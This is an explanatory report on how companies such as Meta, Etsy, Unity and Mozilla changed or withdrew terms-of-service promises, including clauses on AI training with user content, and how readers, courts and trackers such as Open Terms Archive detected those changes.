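Meta also said publishers could still keep its crawlers out with robots.txt, a file listing the pages on a website that crawlers should leave alone. Obeying the file is largely voluntary, and Meta's terms did not commit the company to doing so. Blocking the advertising crawler would also have interfered with a publisher's own advertisements. Coffey replied that if Meta meant what it said, it should have no objection to putting these assurances in the terms. Critics of Zoom and Adobe had asked for the same thing.

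### The Oslo case

On October 23 Meta moved the effective date to November 20. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition law, links the delay to its own "active engagement" with the company. Thomas Höppner, a German competition lawyer, suggested to Nieman Lab that Meta might have delayed to lower the risk of an injunction, since a court may refuse an urgent order if the people asking for it have waited too long.

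If that was the plan, it failed in Norway, where ten media companies asked the Oslo District Court within days for a temporary injunction against Meta. Such an order keeps things as they are until a court has decided the dispute. *Schibsted och NRK drar Meta inför rätta* (Colliander, 2026) lists the companies as NRK, TV 2, Schibsted, Amedia, Polaris, Aller, DN, Mentor Medier, NTB and Hordaland Folkeblad. The Norwegian Media Businesses' Association (MBL), which coordinated the case, said Norway was the first country where anyone had taken the terms to court.

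The companies based their argument on competition law. Lene Eltvik Vindfeld, who chairs MBL, described the terms as abuse of a dominant position, meaning Meta was using its market power to impose conditions its customers would otherwise refuse. The companies' central point was that they had no real choice. MBL said a media company could refuse the terms only by deleting its account, and would then lose contact with its audience on Facebook and Instagram. If it stayed, Meta could use its journalism to build AI services that competed with the companies that had paid for that journalism.

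The news agency NTB does not publish directly on Facebook or Instagram, but its customers do, and their pages can include its articles. The clause might therefore have let Meta obtain NTB's work through a contract that NTB's customers had accepted, much as Zoom could have obtained a patient's words through the therapist's account.

MBL wanted limits on Meta's use of journalism rather than a complete ban. It wanted the contract to say that Meta would respect robots.txt and similar technical restrictions. It also wanted a separate, voluntary and paid agreement for AI training, with no loss of reach for companies that declined. Such agreements already exist. For instance, Schibsted's newspapers supply news to ChatGPT under a partnership with OpenAI.

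On October 28, the court barred Meta Platforms Ireland Limited from putting the change into effect until a court makes a final decision on whether it is lawful, according to the order quoted in ABC Nyheter's *Norske medier vant fram med krav mot Meta i retten* (2026). Skipperø (2026) reports in *Oslo tingrett sa nei til Meta* that the court thought the media companies could lose control of their own content and ordered Meta to pay 1.2 million kroner in legal costs.

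The court temporarily stopped Meta from applying the terms but did not rule that they were unlawful. It is unclear how many customers the order protected. Its operative sentence refers to Meta's commercial terms in general, without naming a country or the ten companies, so read literally, it would stop the change for everyone who contracts with Meta's Irish subsidiary. A narrower reading seems more likely, since ten companies had asked for protection and a court would not normally extend it to Meta's other customers in such a case. Meta suspended the terms everywhere about a week later, so nobody has had to settle the question.

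### The British investigation and the pause

On the day of the Oslo ruling, Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, posted that the company would not change its policies without "a full consultation with industry groups and leaders". He added that Meta would delay the terms again if the consultation ran past November 20.

The CMA (2026) treated this statement as a pause but still opened a formal investigation two days later. The investigation will examine whether Meta holds a dominant position in the UK and, if so, whether it abused that position by imposing unfair terms. The CMA was concerned that businesses would have no choice about whether or how Meta used their content. Meta replied that it welcomed "the opportunity to explain our approach" (Stanciuc, 2026, *CMA opens Meta investigation over use of publishers’ content for AI*).

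Pausing the new terms does not necessarily end the investigation, because it also covers Meta's existing terms (CMA, *Suspected abuse of a dominant position in relation to Meta's commercial terms*, 2026). The CMA expects to gather information until January 2027 and has made no finding against Meta.

By November 3 the press was reporting that Meta had postponed the terms. On November 5 Meta took down the preview and posted a notice that the updates "will not take effect on November 20, 2026" and that the existing terms remained in force. Sources date the pause differently because Stone made his conditional promise on October 28, a week before Meta abandoned the November date.

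Nobody outside Meta can say which pressure mattered most. A Brazilian court had also issued a preliminary injunction, and two American senators, Democrat Adam Schiff and Republican Marsha Blackburn, had asked Meta to withdraw the terms. A Norwegian or British objection alone would not have required Meta to stop in the United States. Meta said only that it was taking its time "to get this right", and it has not promised to drop the clauses.

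### What Etsy announced

Etsy gave its users 51 days' notice. The new terms let Etsy and its "third party partners and vendors" use what members upload "to develop, train, test and improve artificial intelligence and machine learning technologies". For a seller, that includes product photos, descriptions and videos. Etsy also added a passage to its privacy policy that lists listings, reviews and community posts as possible training material.

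*Etsy Expands AI Training Rights Over Seller Content* (Morton, 2026), published on October 29, appears to be the first specialist report. Morton, who covers online marketplaces for sellers, compared the new terms with the old ones. The old terms already gave Etsy a perpetual, irrevocable licence to copy and modify members' content and to let others do so, though their examples were mainly about running and promoting the marketplace, such as translating a listing or enhancing a photo. Because the licence was already so broad, Morton cautioned that the new wording did not necessarily mean Etsy was only now starting to train AI on sellers' work.

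Etsy's past conduct doesn't settle the matter. In experiments it described in August 2025, Etsy was already using sellers' words in an AI tool without training a model on them. The tool answered questions by supplying old discussions among sellers to a finished model along with each question.

A spokesperson told Morton that Etsy wanted to improve the language models behind its tools for sellers, its product search and its fraud detection. Many sellers might have accepted those uses, but the clause did not limit Etsy to them.

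### The closures and the revision

Etsy posted a clarification on November 16. James Ossman, its vice president of customer operations, wrote that the company did not train models to copy sellers' original work or replace their creativity, and that its practices had not changed. But on November 20 The New York Times reported that many longtime shop owners said that week that they had left. The story, which also ran in The Straits Times as *Many Etsy sellers close up shop over site's new AI policy* (2026), also said that Etsy would revise its terms.

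Some of the sellers who left closed established shops. Sataua (2026), in *Etsy's CEO rewrote its AI rules after sellers walked out*, describes Aaron Millard, a Canadian greeting card artist who deleted a shop with 11,200 sales over eight years, a few weeks before Christmas. The stationery company Cognitive Surplus closed its shop after 13 years and 67,000 sales. These closures are better evidence that the clause mattered to sellers than angry posts would be, because closing a shop costs the seller money.

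These stories are poor evidence of how many sellers left. Etsy had 5.8 million active sellers in the third quarter of 2026, and there is no published count of closures. If 5,800 sellers had closed their shops, there could have been thousands of stories, but only 0.1% of sellers would have left.

Etsy published its revision on November 23. Chief executive Kruti Patel Goyal acknowledged that the company should have given sellers more context when it first shared the changes. The main addition, as quoted in *Etsy Revises AI Training Terms Following Seller Backlash* (Morton, 2026), is "We won’t use Your Content to train AI models designed to replace your creativity". Etsy makes a similar promise about models designed to make copycat versions of sellers' products. Ossman had already given much the same assurance, but it will become part of the contract once the revised terms take effect.

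The word "designed" may leave a gap in Etsy's promise. A general image generator isn't designed to copy Millard's cards, but someone could still ask it for a card in Millard's style. Etsy could therefore argue that the promise allowed training such a model. The promise also binds Etsy more clearly than its partners. The terms say only that Etsy's "purpose" in working with partners is to support sellers and not to enable imitation. This describes Etsy's intentions but doesn't explicitly restrict what the partners do.

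Etsy also listed uses for the AI, including search, customer support, advertising and fraud detection. It introduced the list with "for example", so other uses remain possible. Zoom's revised terms, by contrast, contain a closed list.

The licence is still perpetual and irrevocable, and Etsy and its partners may still train AI on members' content. The October text made the training right subject to "any applicable opt-out rights described in our Privacy Policy", but the November revision dropped those words. American sellers probably lost little in practice, because Morton had found no general way for them to opt out and keep selling. Sellers in the European Union and the UK may have a right under data protection law to object to the use of their personal information. Deleting a phrase from the terms shouldn't remove that right, but it may not cover product photos.

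Both versions of the new terms forbid outside companies from training AI on material from Etsy without Etsy's permission, so Etsy has claimed the kind of control over training that its sellers wanted over their own work.

As of early December, the revised terms were still due to take effect on December 16.

### What did advance notice achieve?

The Norwegian companies benefited most from the warning. They obtained their injunction 23 days before the new terms took effect, before Meta had copied anything under them. A court can order a company to stop copying articles, but removing an article's influence from a model already trained on it is much harder. If Meta had changed its terms silently, the same order might have come too late to protect the existing archives.

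Because they had notice, publishers could also refuse the terms in advance. Coffey told Meta that the alliance's members did not consent to the terms and reserved their legal rights, even if the terms took effect. It is uncertain whether such a letter would override a clause that treats continued use as acceptance.

Etsy's sellers could do less with their 51 days' notice. A seller who leaves before December 16 can argue that the new clause never applied to them. But Etsy keeps its perpetual licence under the old terms, and it could reply that this licence already covered AI training.

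The timing made this harder, because most of the notice period fell in the run-up to Christmas. But the mid-December date also let sellers trade through most of the season before deciding. Millard did not want to wait, and told Fortune that protecting a career's worth of artwork mattered more than holiday traffic.

Publishing the text early did not make people understand it. Nieman Lab needed legal experts to work out what Meta's terms might permit, and even news organisations disagreed about what Meta had cut when it reworded them. Etsy's clause was much plainer because it named artificial intelligence explicitly, but the Times story came out more than three weeks after the clause was published, and a seller who first heard of it then had less than four weeks left. The headline *Etsy says it will not use sellers' content to train AI* (Moon, 2026) was also wrongly reassuring, since Etsy had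 ruled out only certain kinds of model.

Above all, neither company let people refuse the clause and stay. A common defense of advance notice, that customers who dislike new terms can leave, holds reasonably well for a file-transfer service, whose customers can send the next file through a competitor. But a newspaper can't move its Facebook readers to another site, and an Etsy seller can't take 3,000 reviews to a new shop. More notice would only have given them longer to consider the same bad options. A setting that let them decline AI training and keep their accounts would have helped them more, even with only a week's warning.

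The length of the notice doesn't explain the results either. Publishers had fifteen days between Nieman Lab's report and Meta's original deadline, and Meta suspended everything. Etsy's sellers had more than three times as long but got only a qualified promise. Zoom's customers had no effective notice, yet Zoom gave up training on their calls within a week of the first article.

Two cases are too few to isolate the cause, and Meta may yet bring its clauses back. But the publishers had advantages that Etsy's sellers lacked. They had trade associations and lawyers, and Norway's media companies could go to court together. They also had a legal argument that didn't depend on notice, because a dominant company can break competition law by imposing unfair terms even if it announces them months ahead.

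## What happened when Unity and Mozilla withdrew promises they had made to users?

Unity, which makes software for building video games, deleted a promise that developers could stay on the terms they started with. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, deleted a promise that it would never sell users' personal data. These are the closest consumer precedents for an edited safety pledge because both companies removed limits they had set for themselves, whereas Meta and Etsy added clauses about what they could do with other people's material.

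### What Unity promised in 2019

Unity made its promise in response to an earlier dispute over its terms. On December 5, 2018, Unity published terms that many developers thought would restrict their choice of outside cloud services. It also withdrew the licences of Improbable, a company that sold one such service. Unity backed down after about a week of complaints in January 2019.

Ante (2019) announced Unity's retreat on January 16 in *Updated Terms of Service and commitment to being an open platform* and added two promises. Developers who obtained a version of Unity and didn't upgrade their project "should be able to stick to that version of the TOS". Unity would also post changes to its terms on GitHub, a site that hosts code and its revision history, to "give developers full transparency about what changes are happening, and when".

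Unity also wrote the first promise into its contract. runevision's *Unity versions not affected by Unity Runtime Fee* reproduces the clause from the terms of October 13, 2022. Unity could update the terms "at any time for any reason and without notice". But if an update would "adversely impact your rights", developers could keep using that year's versions of the software under the old terms until they moved to a later year's version. A studio that began a game on Unity 2021 could therefore finish and sell it under the old terms, as long as it didn't move the project to Unity 2022. Developers were responsible for keeping "complete records" to prove that the older terms applied to them.

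This mattered because a game can take years to make, and moving a half-finished one to another engine can mean rebuilding much of it. One developer told NPR, in a story carried by Michigan Public (2023), that many people had "kind of staked our lives on these platforms". Unity seems to have understood this in 2019. A commenter on runevision's page quotes a Reddit user, apparently John Riccitiello, then Unity's chief executive. The user wrote that developers who spent many years on a game would expect to keep the terms they started with, and added, "We will not make TOS changes retroactive."

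### The two removals

Unity took down the GitHub repository first, in mid-2022. Game World Observer (2023) summarised the findings of a Reddit user called Darkfrost, who dated the deletion to June. But GamerBraves found an archived copy from July 16, so the deletion probably happened a little later than June.

On April 3, 2023, Unity published new terms for its Editor, the program in which developers build their games. The new terms no longer included the right to stay on earlier terms. Zarfhome's *Unity followup* (2023) also found the clause granting this right in the October 2022 terms but not in the April ones.

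Unity's clause was almost certainly older than Game World Observer reported. The site said it was added in about mid-2022, but Ante described the right as already in effect in January 2019, and an earlier wording quoted by Zarfhome uses Unity's 2018 releases as its example.

The April terms also changed what developers had to pay to distribute a finished game, from "all applicable subscription fees" to "applicable fees, if any". The new wording was vague enough to allow a new kind of charge, and runevision suspected that Unity had chosen it for that reason.

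On September 12, 2023, Unity announced the Runtime Fee, a charge for each new installation of a game that had passed certain revenue and download thresholds. It would start on January 1, 2024, and cover games already on sale. Developers checked the old terms to see whether Unity could do this, and Darkfrost's post about the two removals spread quickly. By then the clause had been missing for more than five months and the repository for over a year. Mega Crit, the studio behind *Slay the Spire*, called the retroactive pricing "a violation of trust" and pointed to Darkfrost's post. It said it would move its new game to another engine.

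### Did the old promise still bind Unity?

Unity's lawyers thought the company could add fees at any time, according to a Unity employee who passed on their answer in a forum reply. They said Unity was giving more than three months' notice and that "the only version of our terms is the most current version".

runevision answered that a company can change a contract afterwards only as far as the other side has agreed in advance. Developers had agreed to a contract that let them refuse harmful changes. On this reading, deleting the clause in April 2023 made no difference to someone still using Unity 2022, because that person had never had to accept the April terms.

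In *Understanding Unity's recent changes to its Terms of Services*, the law firm Taylor Wessing took a view closer to Unity's and thought the episode could count as a breach of trust rather than of law. Unity had made the promise in its Editor terms, but its general terms of service took precedence and required anyone who disliked a change to stop using Unity. The firm thought developers might still have an argument under promissory estoppel, a doctrine that lets a court hold someone to a promise on which others have relied.

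This may be right under contract law, though Unity backed down before a court had to decide. But it does little to defend Unity's conduct. If the general terms always prevailed, the promise in the Editor terms gave developers little protection even while it was there, and Unity let them think otherwise for four years.

### Why Unity said it had deleted the repository

On September 22, Whitten (2023) apologised in *An open letter to our community* on behalf of the Unity division that makes the engine. The revised fee would apply only from the next long-term release, due in 2024. Developers could stay on the terms for the version they were using, as Unity had already promised in 2019.

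That day a Unity representative also said on X that the company had taken down the missing repository well before announcing the fee "because the views were so low", as Kerr (2023) reports in *Unity removed terms of service from Github because "views were so low"*. Marc Whitten told Kerr that the removal had nothing to do with the fee, and admitted he had learned only the week before that the repository existed.

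The explanation is believable, since Unity deleted the repository more than a year before it announced the fee. Whitten's admission also suggests that Unity's leaders had forgotten what the company promised in 2019, which is less sinister than Darkfrost's account. But low traffic is a poor reason to delete a version history, because few people need one until a dispute starts. The restored repository takes up about 40 kilobytes, less than a typical photo, so keeping it online would have cost Unity almost nothing.

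Unity also explained only why it had removed the repository. It did not say why it had removed the clause from the contract, which was the more serious change.

A spokesperson later told Kerr that the terms were "never removed", because they had always been on Unity's legal page. That was true of the current terms, but runevision found that the page's link to the "prior version" led to terms that Unity had replaced in October 2022. The version in force from then until April 2023, the last with the clause, was missing. Unity had made developers responsible for keeping records of their old terms, then stopped keeping a full set itself, so they had to get the missing version from the Internet Archive, which saves copies of web pages.

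### What Unity restored

Unity had republished the repository by September 25, with versions going back to June 2016. The list on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of public code, includes the October 2022 terms that had been missing from Unity's own site.

Unity notes that in September 2023 it changed the email address attached to every entry in the restored history. This was probably housekeeping, but it also changed the entries' identifiers, because Git, the software behind GitHub, calculates them partly from details like the address. Matching the history against identifiers noted before the deletion therefore can't confirm that it is unaltered. Anyone checking would have to compare the texts with older copies.

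Unity took longer to restore the contractual right. Unity (2023) announced on November 6 that the right was back in the Editor terms. The new clause improved on the old one by letting developers who stay on their current version keep "the prior accepted Software Terms and Terms of Service". The protection therefore now covers the general terms, which Taylor Wessing thought had overridden the old clause. The terms Unity (2023) published that day also ruled out the Runtime Fee, or any revenue share, for games made with Unity 2022 or earlier unless the developer upgraded.

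Some developers were not reassured. One asked on Unity's forum what would stop the company from deleting the repository and silently removing the protection again, and concluded that nothing would. Another pointed out that people who had already started games on early 2023 releases had to choose between staying on a version that would soon stop receiving bug fixes and accepting the fee to get the long-term release. Ante had acknowledged in 2019 that staying on old terms was practical only for developers who could still get bug fixes.

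Unity cancelled the fee altogether on September 12, 2024. The Editor terms that Unity (2024) published that October kept the right to stay on earlier terms, though subscription prices could still rise at renewal. The cancellation probably did more for trust than the restored clause because it removed what developers feared, but we have no good measure of either effect. In the Unity forum's discussion of the cancellation, a user who said they liked the engine still listed the deleted repository among the reasons for the backlash.

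The forum user had good reason to ask about a second removal. The general terms that Unity (2026) published in January 2026 and replaced in June let it modify all its terms "without prior notice". Where a more specific document set out another procedure for changes, Unity could follow that procedure "at Unity's option". A developer could reply that the 2023 clause had preserved the earlier general terms as well. But a similar conflict between two documents caused the trouble in 2023, and Unity missed another chance to settle it. Unity has at least kept its word on the fee. The Editor terms that Unity (2026) published on June 30, 2026 rule out a runtime fee for games made with Unity 6 or any earlier version.

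### Mozilla's "never will"

Mozilla's promise was much simpler. An FAQ on its website included the question of whether Firefox sold users' personal data. Forrester's *Firefox Goes Off Brand* preserves the answer: "Nope. Never have, never will." It ended, "That's a promise."

In late February 2025 Mozilla announced the first official terms of use for Firefox. According to LWN (2025), a news site for the free software community, Mozilla said the terms would give users "more transparency" about their rights. New users would have to acknowledge them from early March, and existing users later in the year. But much of the attention went to Mozilla's decision to remove from its website a promise not to sell users' data.

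Users could see the deletion because Mozilla builds its website from code in a public GitHub repository. One page had said that Firefox, unlike other big browsers, was backed by a non-profit, and that it "doesn't sell your personal data to advertisers". The new version kept the first claim and dropped the second. The code contained both versions, with a switch that showed the new one once the terms of use were live. At least one reader saw the old wording still in the file and concluded that Mozilla had only rephrased the promise, but accepted the correction when another user explained the switch. The deletion was visible in the public record, but readers had to understand the code to recognize it.

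Mozilla explained that some laws define a "sale" of data so broadly that it could no longer make the promise without qualification. It maintained that it did not sell data as most people understand the term. California's privacy law, for example, does count an exchange of personal information for something of value as a sale, even if the company receives no money. If a browser maker told an advertiser which devices clicked on a sponsored link and got better terms on its next contract in return, a careful lawyer might call that selling data, though few users would.

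### Legal caution or a change of conduct?

Unity went on to do what it had promised not to do. Five months after deleting the clause, it announced a fee for games that developers had already released, and its lawyers argued that older terms no longer counted. Nobody has shown that Unity deleted the clause in order to introduce the fee, and Game World Observer allowed that the two might be unrelated, but developers had still lost a protection just before they needed it.

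Legal caution is a better explanation for Mozilla's change, but it does not explain the timing, since California's definition had been in force since 2020 and Mozilla acted in 2025. It also implies that Mozilla was sharing something with its partners that a court might call a sale. If so, "never have" may already have been untrue in the legal sense before Mozilla deleted it. The deletion would then be a correction, which a company should make when it can no longer stand behind a statement. The security writer Michael Taggart, quoted by LWN, doubted that Mozilla was "going evil" but called the change "at best clumsy".

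Mozilla could have corrected the promise instead of dropping it, for instance by stating that it does not give anyone a user's browsing history in exchange for money, and then listing what it does share and with whom. Those statements would have been much easier to check than its assurance about what "most people" mean by selling.

Firefox users had less at stake than Unity's developers, since switching browsers takes minutes and switching game engines can take months. But many had chosen Firefox for its position on privacy, so Forrester thought the change hit privacy-conscious consumers particularly hard. Unity repaired part of the damage by restoring what it had deleted. Mozilla explained its change without restoring the old promise, and some users still regarded the promise as broken.

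### How withdrawing a promise differs from changing a term

Zoom gave itself a new permission when it added AI training to its content licence. When Mozilla deleted an answer on its website, users lost a clear statement they could cite against the company if its conduct changed, but Mozilla gained no new right to sell data because its privacy policy and the law still set the limits. Unity had made its promise in both a blog post and its contract, so developers also lost a possible legal right when Unity deleted the clause.

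Deletions are also harder to notice than additions. A customer who read Zoom's terms in August 2023 could find the words "machine learning" and object to them. But only a developer who had an older copy of Unity's terms, or remembered them well, could have noticed that same month that a paragraph was missing.

Advance notice also does less to fix the problem when a company withdraws a promise. A company that wants new rights over uploads can announce them and apply them only to future uploads, leaving the terms for earlier ones unchanged. But Mozilla's "never will" had no end date, so even if it had emailed every Firefox user a month ahead, it would still have been taking back something people had relied on when they chose the browser. Unity could have ended its promise more fairly by dropping it only for future versions and confirming in writing that it still covered existing ones.

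### Who holds the record?

Both companies published their own revision histories. Unity kept an extra copy of its terms in a public repository, which somebody had to maintain and which the company could delete without affecting anything else. Mozilla published the working code for its website, so editing the page left a public trace whether or not anyone at Mozilla thought about transparency. Mozilla would have had to stop publishing the code to hide the edit.

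It could still do that, as Unity did with its repository. A company-run history is useful for as long as the company maintains it, and the company may lose interest in it or find it embarrassing while people still need it. Copies outside the company's control are safer, whether held by the Internet Archive, independent trackers or individual users. According to Ecosyste.ms, GitHub users had made 64 copies of Unity's restored repository by April 2025, and those would survive if Unity deleted the original again.

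## Who notices a change, and what do terms trackers add?

Saved copies of old terms help users only if somebody compares them with the new ones. Customers seldom do, because few read the terms at all. Most of the changes described so far became widely known when a journalist, a blogger or an angry customer happened to check the terms. Terms trackers regularly save companies' terms and show what changed between versions, so finding a change depends less on luck.

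### How many people read the terms?

Surveys are a weak guide to how many people read contracts, since people may not like to admit that they skip them. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009) avoided this problem by tracking the web browsing of 45,091 American households in January 2007. The households had agreed to install software that logged every page they opened and how long they stayed on it. The researchers counted how often visitors to the websites of 66 companies that sold software or gave it away online opened the licence agreement. They left out companies that made customers click "I agree" at the checkout, so anyone who opened the licence did so by choice.

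Visitors opened a licence in 55 of 120,545 visits to software companies' websites, or about one in 2,200. Many were probably just browsing, but even among people who reached the checkout at some point in the month, only 6 of 3,534 had opened a licence.

Most people who opened a licence can't have read much of it. Half left the page within 29 seconds, long enough to read about 140 words, and the average licence had 2,277. When Bakos and colleagues published the final version of the study in 2014, covering 90 companies, they again found that only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence. Because comparison shopping online takes so little effort, they concluded that the main obstacle seemed to be reading and understanding the licence, not getting access to it.

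In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) asked 543 people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network, and showed them its terms of service. The terms said that NameDrop could share users' data with the National Security Agency and with employers, and that users would give up their first-born child in exchange for access.

About 74% of participants skipped the privacy policy by choosing a "quick join" option. All participants saw the terms of service and spent an average of 51 seconds on them, though reading them should have taken at least 15 minutes. In the end, 93% accepted the terms, and 98% missed the absurd clauses, so only about eleven people noticed them.

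Sovern's *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network* reports that the participants were undergraduates in a communications class. Students joining a network for a study may be less careful than people uploading their own photos to a real one. A few might also have read the clause and accepted it anyway, knowing that no court would give NameDrop a child, so the 98% is a better measure of inattention than the 93%. Youth doesn't seem to explain the results, though. The study's researchers later tested 500 adults aged 50 and over, and Public Citizen's *Study finds 83% of consumers agreed to social network terms of service* describes what those adults agreed to give up as a kidney or an eyeball.

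Reading the terms seemed to make the few people who tried it more likely to refuse. People who refused NameDrop's terms had spent 90 seconds longer on them than people who accepted.

*The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* describes how the software company PC Pitstop tested whether customers read its licence. The company included a clause offering a reward to users who read that far and got in touch. Four months passed before someone claimed the $1,000 prize.

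### Can a few readers protect everyone else?

Some legal scholars have argued that most people can ignore contracts without much harm. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde set out the main version of this argument, now called the informed minority theory, in 1979. Suppose some customers read the terms and refuse to buy when the terms are bad. A seller who can't tell these customers from the rest has to offer everyone the same terms. If there are enough readers, the seller loses more by driving them away than it saves by offering bad terms, so everyone gets good ones.

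The number of readers needed to make a company offer fair terms depends on what those terms cost. Suppose a company sells a $50 program to 1,000 customers, and fair terms would include a year of support that costs the company $10 per customer. Offering those terms would cost $10,000. If the company refuses, it loses $50 for each customer who reads the terms and leaves, so it gains by refusing unless at least 200 do.

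Bakos and colleagues made much the same calculation. They put the cost of support at about 20% of a program's price, a rough figure based on what 40 software companies charged for it. On that assumption, 200 in every 1,000 shoppers would have to read the licence for the theory to hold, but they had found only one or two. They also checked whether shoppers were learning about licences from other websites. Across 148,552 visits to the software companies' sites, only three shoppers had opened a page about licence terms on any of 25 popular consumer and technology sites.

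The 20% figure is debatable, and a much smaller minority could protect customers on terms that cost the seller almost nothing. But Adobe's experience is discouraging even for those terms. Adobe said it had never trained generative AI on customers' work, so promising not to should have cost it little, yet it added that promise only after an uproar.

Changes to terms are a problem for the theory, which only requires careful customers to read a contract before buying. To keep protecting the others, those customers would have to read it again after each revision. In the NameDrop study, people who felt overloaded by such texts were less likely to read them, both at sign-up and after a change.

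Of 264 consumer software licences, 39% materially changed at least one term between 2003 and 2010, and some changed as many as fourteen. On average, the licences became more favourable to sellers and several hundred words longer. Comparing only two dates misses anything a company added and then removed in between, so companies may have made more changes. Still, most of the licences showed no material change, so someone who reread them all every month would have spent nearly all of that time on unchanged text.

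### When one reader is enough

Even if very few users read the terms, one reader with an audience can publicize a change. If a service has ten million users and one in 1,000 opens the terms, that is 10,000 people. The company would hardly notice losing them as customers, but any one of them could write an article.

In *Consumer-Driven Changes to Online Form Contracts*, Taylor (2011) searched two technology news sites, Digg and Slashdot, for online protests by American consumers against companies' terms between 2000 and 2009. Taylor found 18 protests, and companies changed the disputed terms in 12 of them. When a company responded, it usually did so within a week of the first story.

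The number of articles mattered less than where the story started. Adobe and Microsoft backed down after little coverage. Stories that began on busy websites generally did better, but one that began on a small site could succeed if it reached the right people, as when players of a video game complained on its maker's own forum.

Fourteen of the 18 protests concerned terms or products that were new or recently updated, and companies gave way in 11 of those, compared with one of the other four. This suggests that people mostly look at terms when something has just changed, and that a company whose change goes unnoticed at first may face little pressure later. The sample is small, and it over-represents successful protests because Taylor drew it from sites that featured stories readers liked, where a complaint that nobody shared would rarely have appeared.

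Facebook's dispute in February 2009 was the best known of the 18. On February 4, Facebook removed a sentence saying that its licence to users' content would expire when they took the content down. The Consumerist, a consumer news site, criticised the change on February 15. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, published an explanation the next day, but the story kept spreading, and Facebook restored the old terms on February 18.

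The Small Print Project, a website devoted to unfair contracts, ran what Taylor calls essentially the same story about Facebook's terms in October 2007, before The Consumerist did, but it had little effect. Its writers read contracts more closely than The Consumerist's but had a smaller audience, and none of the site's stories appears to have led a company to change its terms.

### How long did the changes go unnoticed?

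The detection lag is the time between the publication of a change and its first wide public notice. The dates of the main episodes give these figures:

| Company | Text published | First wide notice | Lag | What drew attention to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | February 4, 2009 | February 15, 2009 | 11 days | A consumer news site |
| Zoom | March 31, 2023 | August 6, 2023 | 128 days | A technology news site |
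| Unity | April 3, 2023 | About September 12, 2023 | About 162 days | Unity's announcement of a new fee |
| Adobe | February 17, 2024 | About June 6, 2024 | About 110 days | Adobe's own re-acceptance prompt |
| Meta | By mid-October 2026 | October 15, 2026 | Probably days or weeks | A news site about journalism |
| Etsy | October 26, 2026 | October 29, 2026 | 3 days | A specialist in online marketplaces |

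Some of these dates are debatable. Zoom's lag falls to ten days if it is counted from July 27, when the company's March terms may have taken effect. Etsy's lag grows to 25 days if "wide notice" means a story in the national press.

The last column matters more than the exact number of days. Adobe's users learned of the February change after 110 days because Adobe showed it to them. If Adobe had sent the prompt in September, the lag would have been more than six months. Unity's developers checked the old terms because the company had announced a fee that seemed to break them. Facebook and Zoom are the only cases in which an outsider found a change already in force without a new action by the company triggering the search. Meta and Etsy had published their terms before the effective date, which gave reporters a reason to read them.

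We can't treat the average of these numbers as typical, because they come only from changes that somebody noticed. Suppose users discover four of ten silent changes, after 3, 10, 110 and 128 days, and never discover the other six. The average lag for the four known cases is about 63 days, but most of the changes stay hidden for good. Publicity can also push the average up, because a change that a company seems to have hidden for months makes a better story than one that users spotted within days.

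A fair estimate would start from the changes rather than the scandals. A researcher could draw a few hundred material changes at random from an archive of companies' terms and search for the first public mention of each. This requires an archive that records changes whether or not anybody complains, which trackers provide.

### TOSBack and its successors

The first well-known tracker, TOSBack, grew out of the Facebook dispute. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, launched it later in 2009. TOSBack followed more than three dozen policies from Facebook, Google, eBay and other large websites, listed changes as they appeared, and showed the old and new texts side by side. EFF's Tim Jones said that "most people become aware of these terms only when there's a problem".

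EFF lawyer Fred von Lohmann said that some changes were good for consumers, and EFF left TOSBack's readers to judge which ones were.

Volunteers later did much of the work. Jimm Stout of Terms of Service; Didn't Read, a project in which users rate companies' terms, maintained a third version of the software and asked others to add policies to it. Since October 2020, TOSBack has displayed changes collected by another project, Open Terms Archive, which describes TOSBack as its ancestor.

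Open Terms Archive is much larger. Its website lists eight collections containing 1,432 documents, though some documents may appear in more than one. The largest collection, which volunteers contribute to and which came partly from TOSBack, has 683 documents from 322 services. Another collection covers 19 popular generative AI services.

Two of the eight collections have closed. One followed social media during French elections and stopped in September 2022. The other covered online platforms' terms for business users and stopped in August 2024. The remaining six contain 1,114 documents in total. Anyone may reuse the software if they share their improvements, so a collection can continue after its founders stop maintaining it, but only if someone else takes over.

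### How Open Terms Archive records a change

The process starts with a declaration, a short file that names a document and tells the software where to find it. For an imaginary photo-sharing site, a simplified declaration might look like this:

```
service:   Example Photos
document:  Terms of Service
fetch:     the address of the terms page
select:    .main_content
```

The "fetch" line gives the page to download, and the "select" line gives the part to keep. Here ".main_content" is the label in the page's code for the box containing the terms. Without the "select" line, the software would also compare the menu and any advertisements, and would report a change whenever the site announced a sale.

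Once a contributor has added the declaration, the software downloads the page several times a day and saves an unaltered copy, called a snapshot. It then extracts the selected part and compares the text with the last recorded version. If the text has changed, the software stores it as a new dated version.

Keeping the snapshot as well as the cleaned text is a sensible precaution. If a contributor selected the wrong box, someone can correct the declaration and extract the terms again from the saved page.

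The last step is to publish the diff, a comparison that marks what the company added and removed. Suppose the photo site extends its content licence. The diff would show the old line with a minus sign and the new one with a plus sign:

```
- You let us copy your photos to operate the service.
+ You let us copy your photos to operate the service and to train machine learning models.
```

Most real diffs are harder to interpret. A sample on Open Terms Archive's website shows two edits to a passage about face recognition in Facebook's privacy policy. The old text said that face templates "may constitute" specially protected data under the laws of the user's country. The new text says they "are" such data under EU law. The change from "may constitute" to "are" sounds like a concession to users. The change to EU law could narrow the statement or just simplify it for European readers. Both edits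 are easy to see in the diff, but a lawyer would still have to work out what they mean.

A tracker also supplies reliable dates, which are useful even after a dispute has started. The software checks each page several times a day, so it can usually date a change to within a few hours. News organisations disagreed about whether Meta had removed a word or a whole sentence in October 2026, and about which day it did so. Dated copies of the page would have settled both questions. Such copies would also reveal edits made without updating the date at the top of a page, like the change of company name in Zoom's terms.

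### Where trackers fail

A declaration can stop working even if the terms haven't changed. If the photo site redesigns its pages and renames the box ".legal_text", software looking for ".main_content" will find nothing until someone notices and repairs the declaration. If that takes six weeks and the company revises its terms in the meantime, the tracker will show that the text changed during those weeks, but not when or whether it changed more than once.

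Websites can also block automated visitors. The tracker may receive an error message or a page asking it to prove it is human, and if its declaration is carelessly written, it could record that page as the new terms. Terms that appear only after a user logs in are even harder to track.

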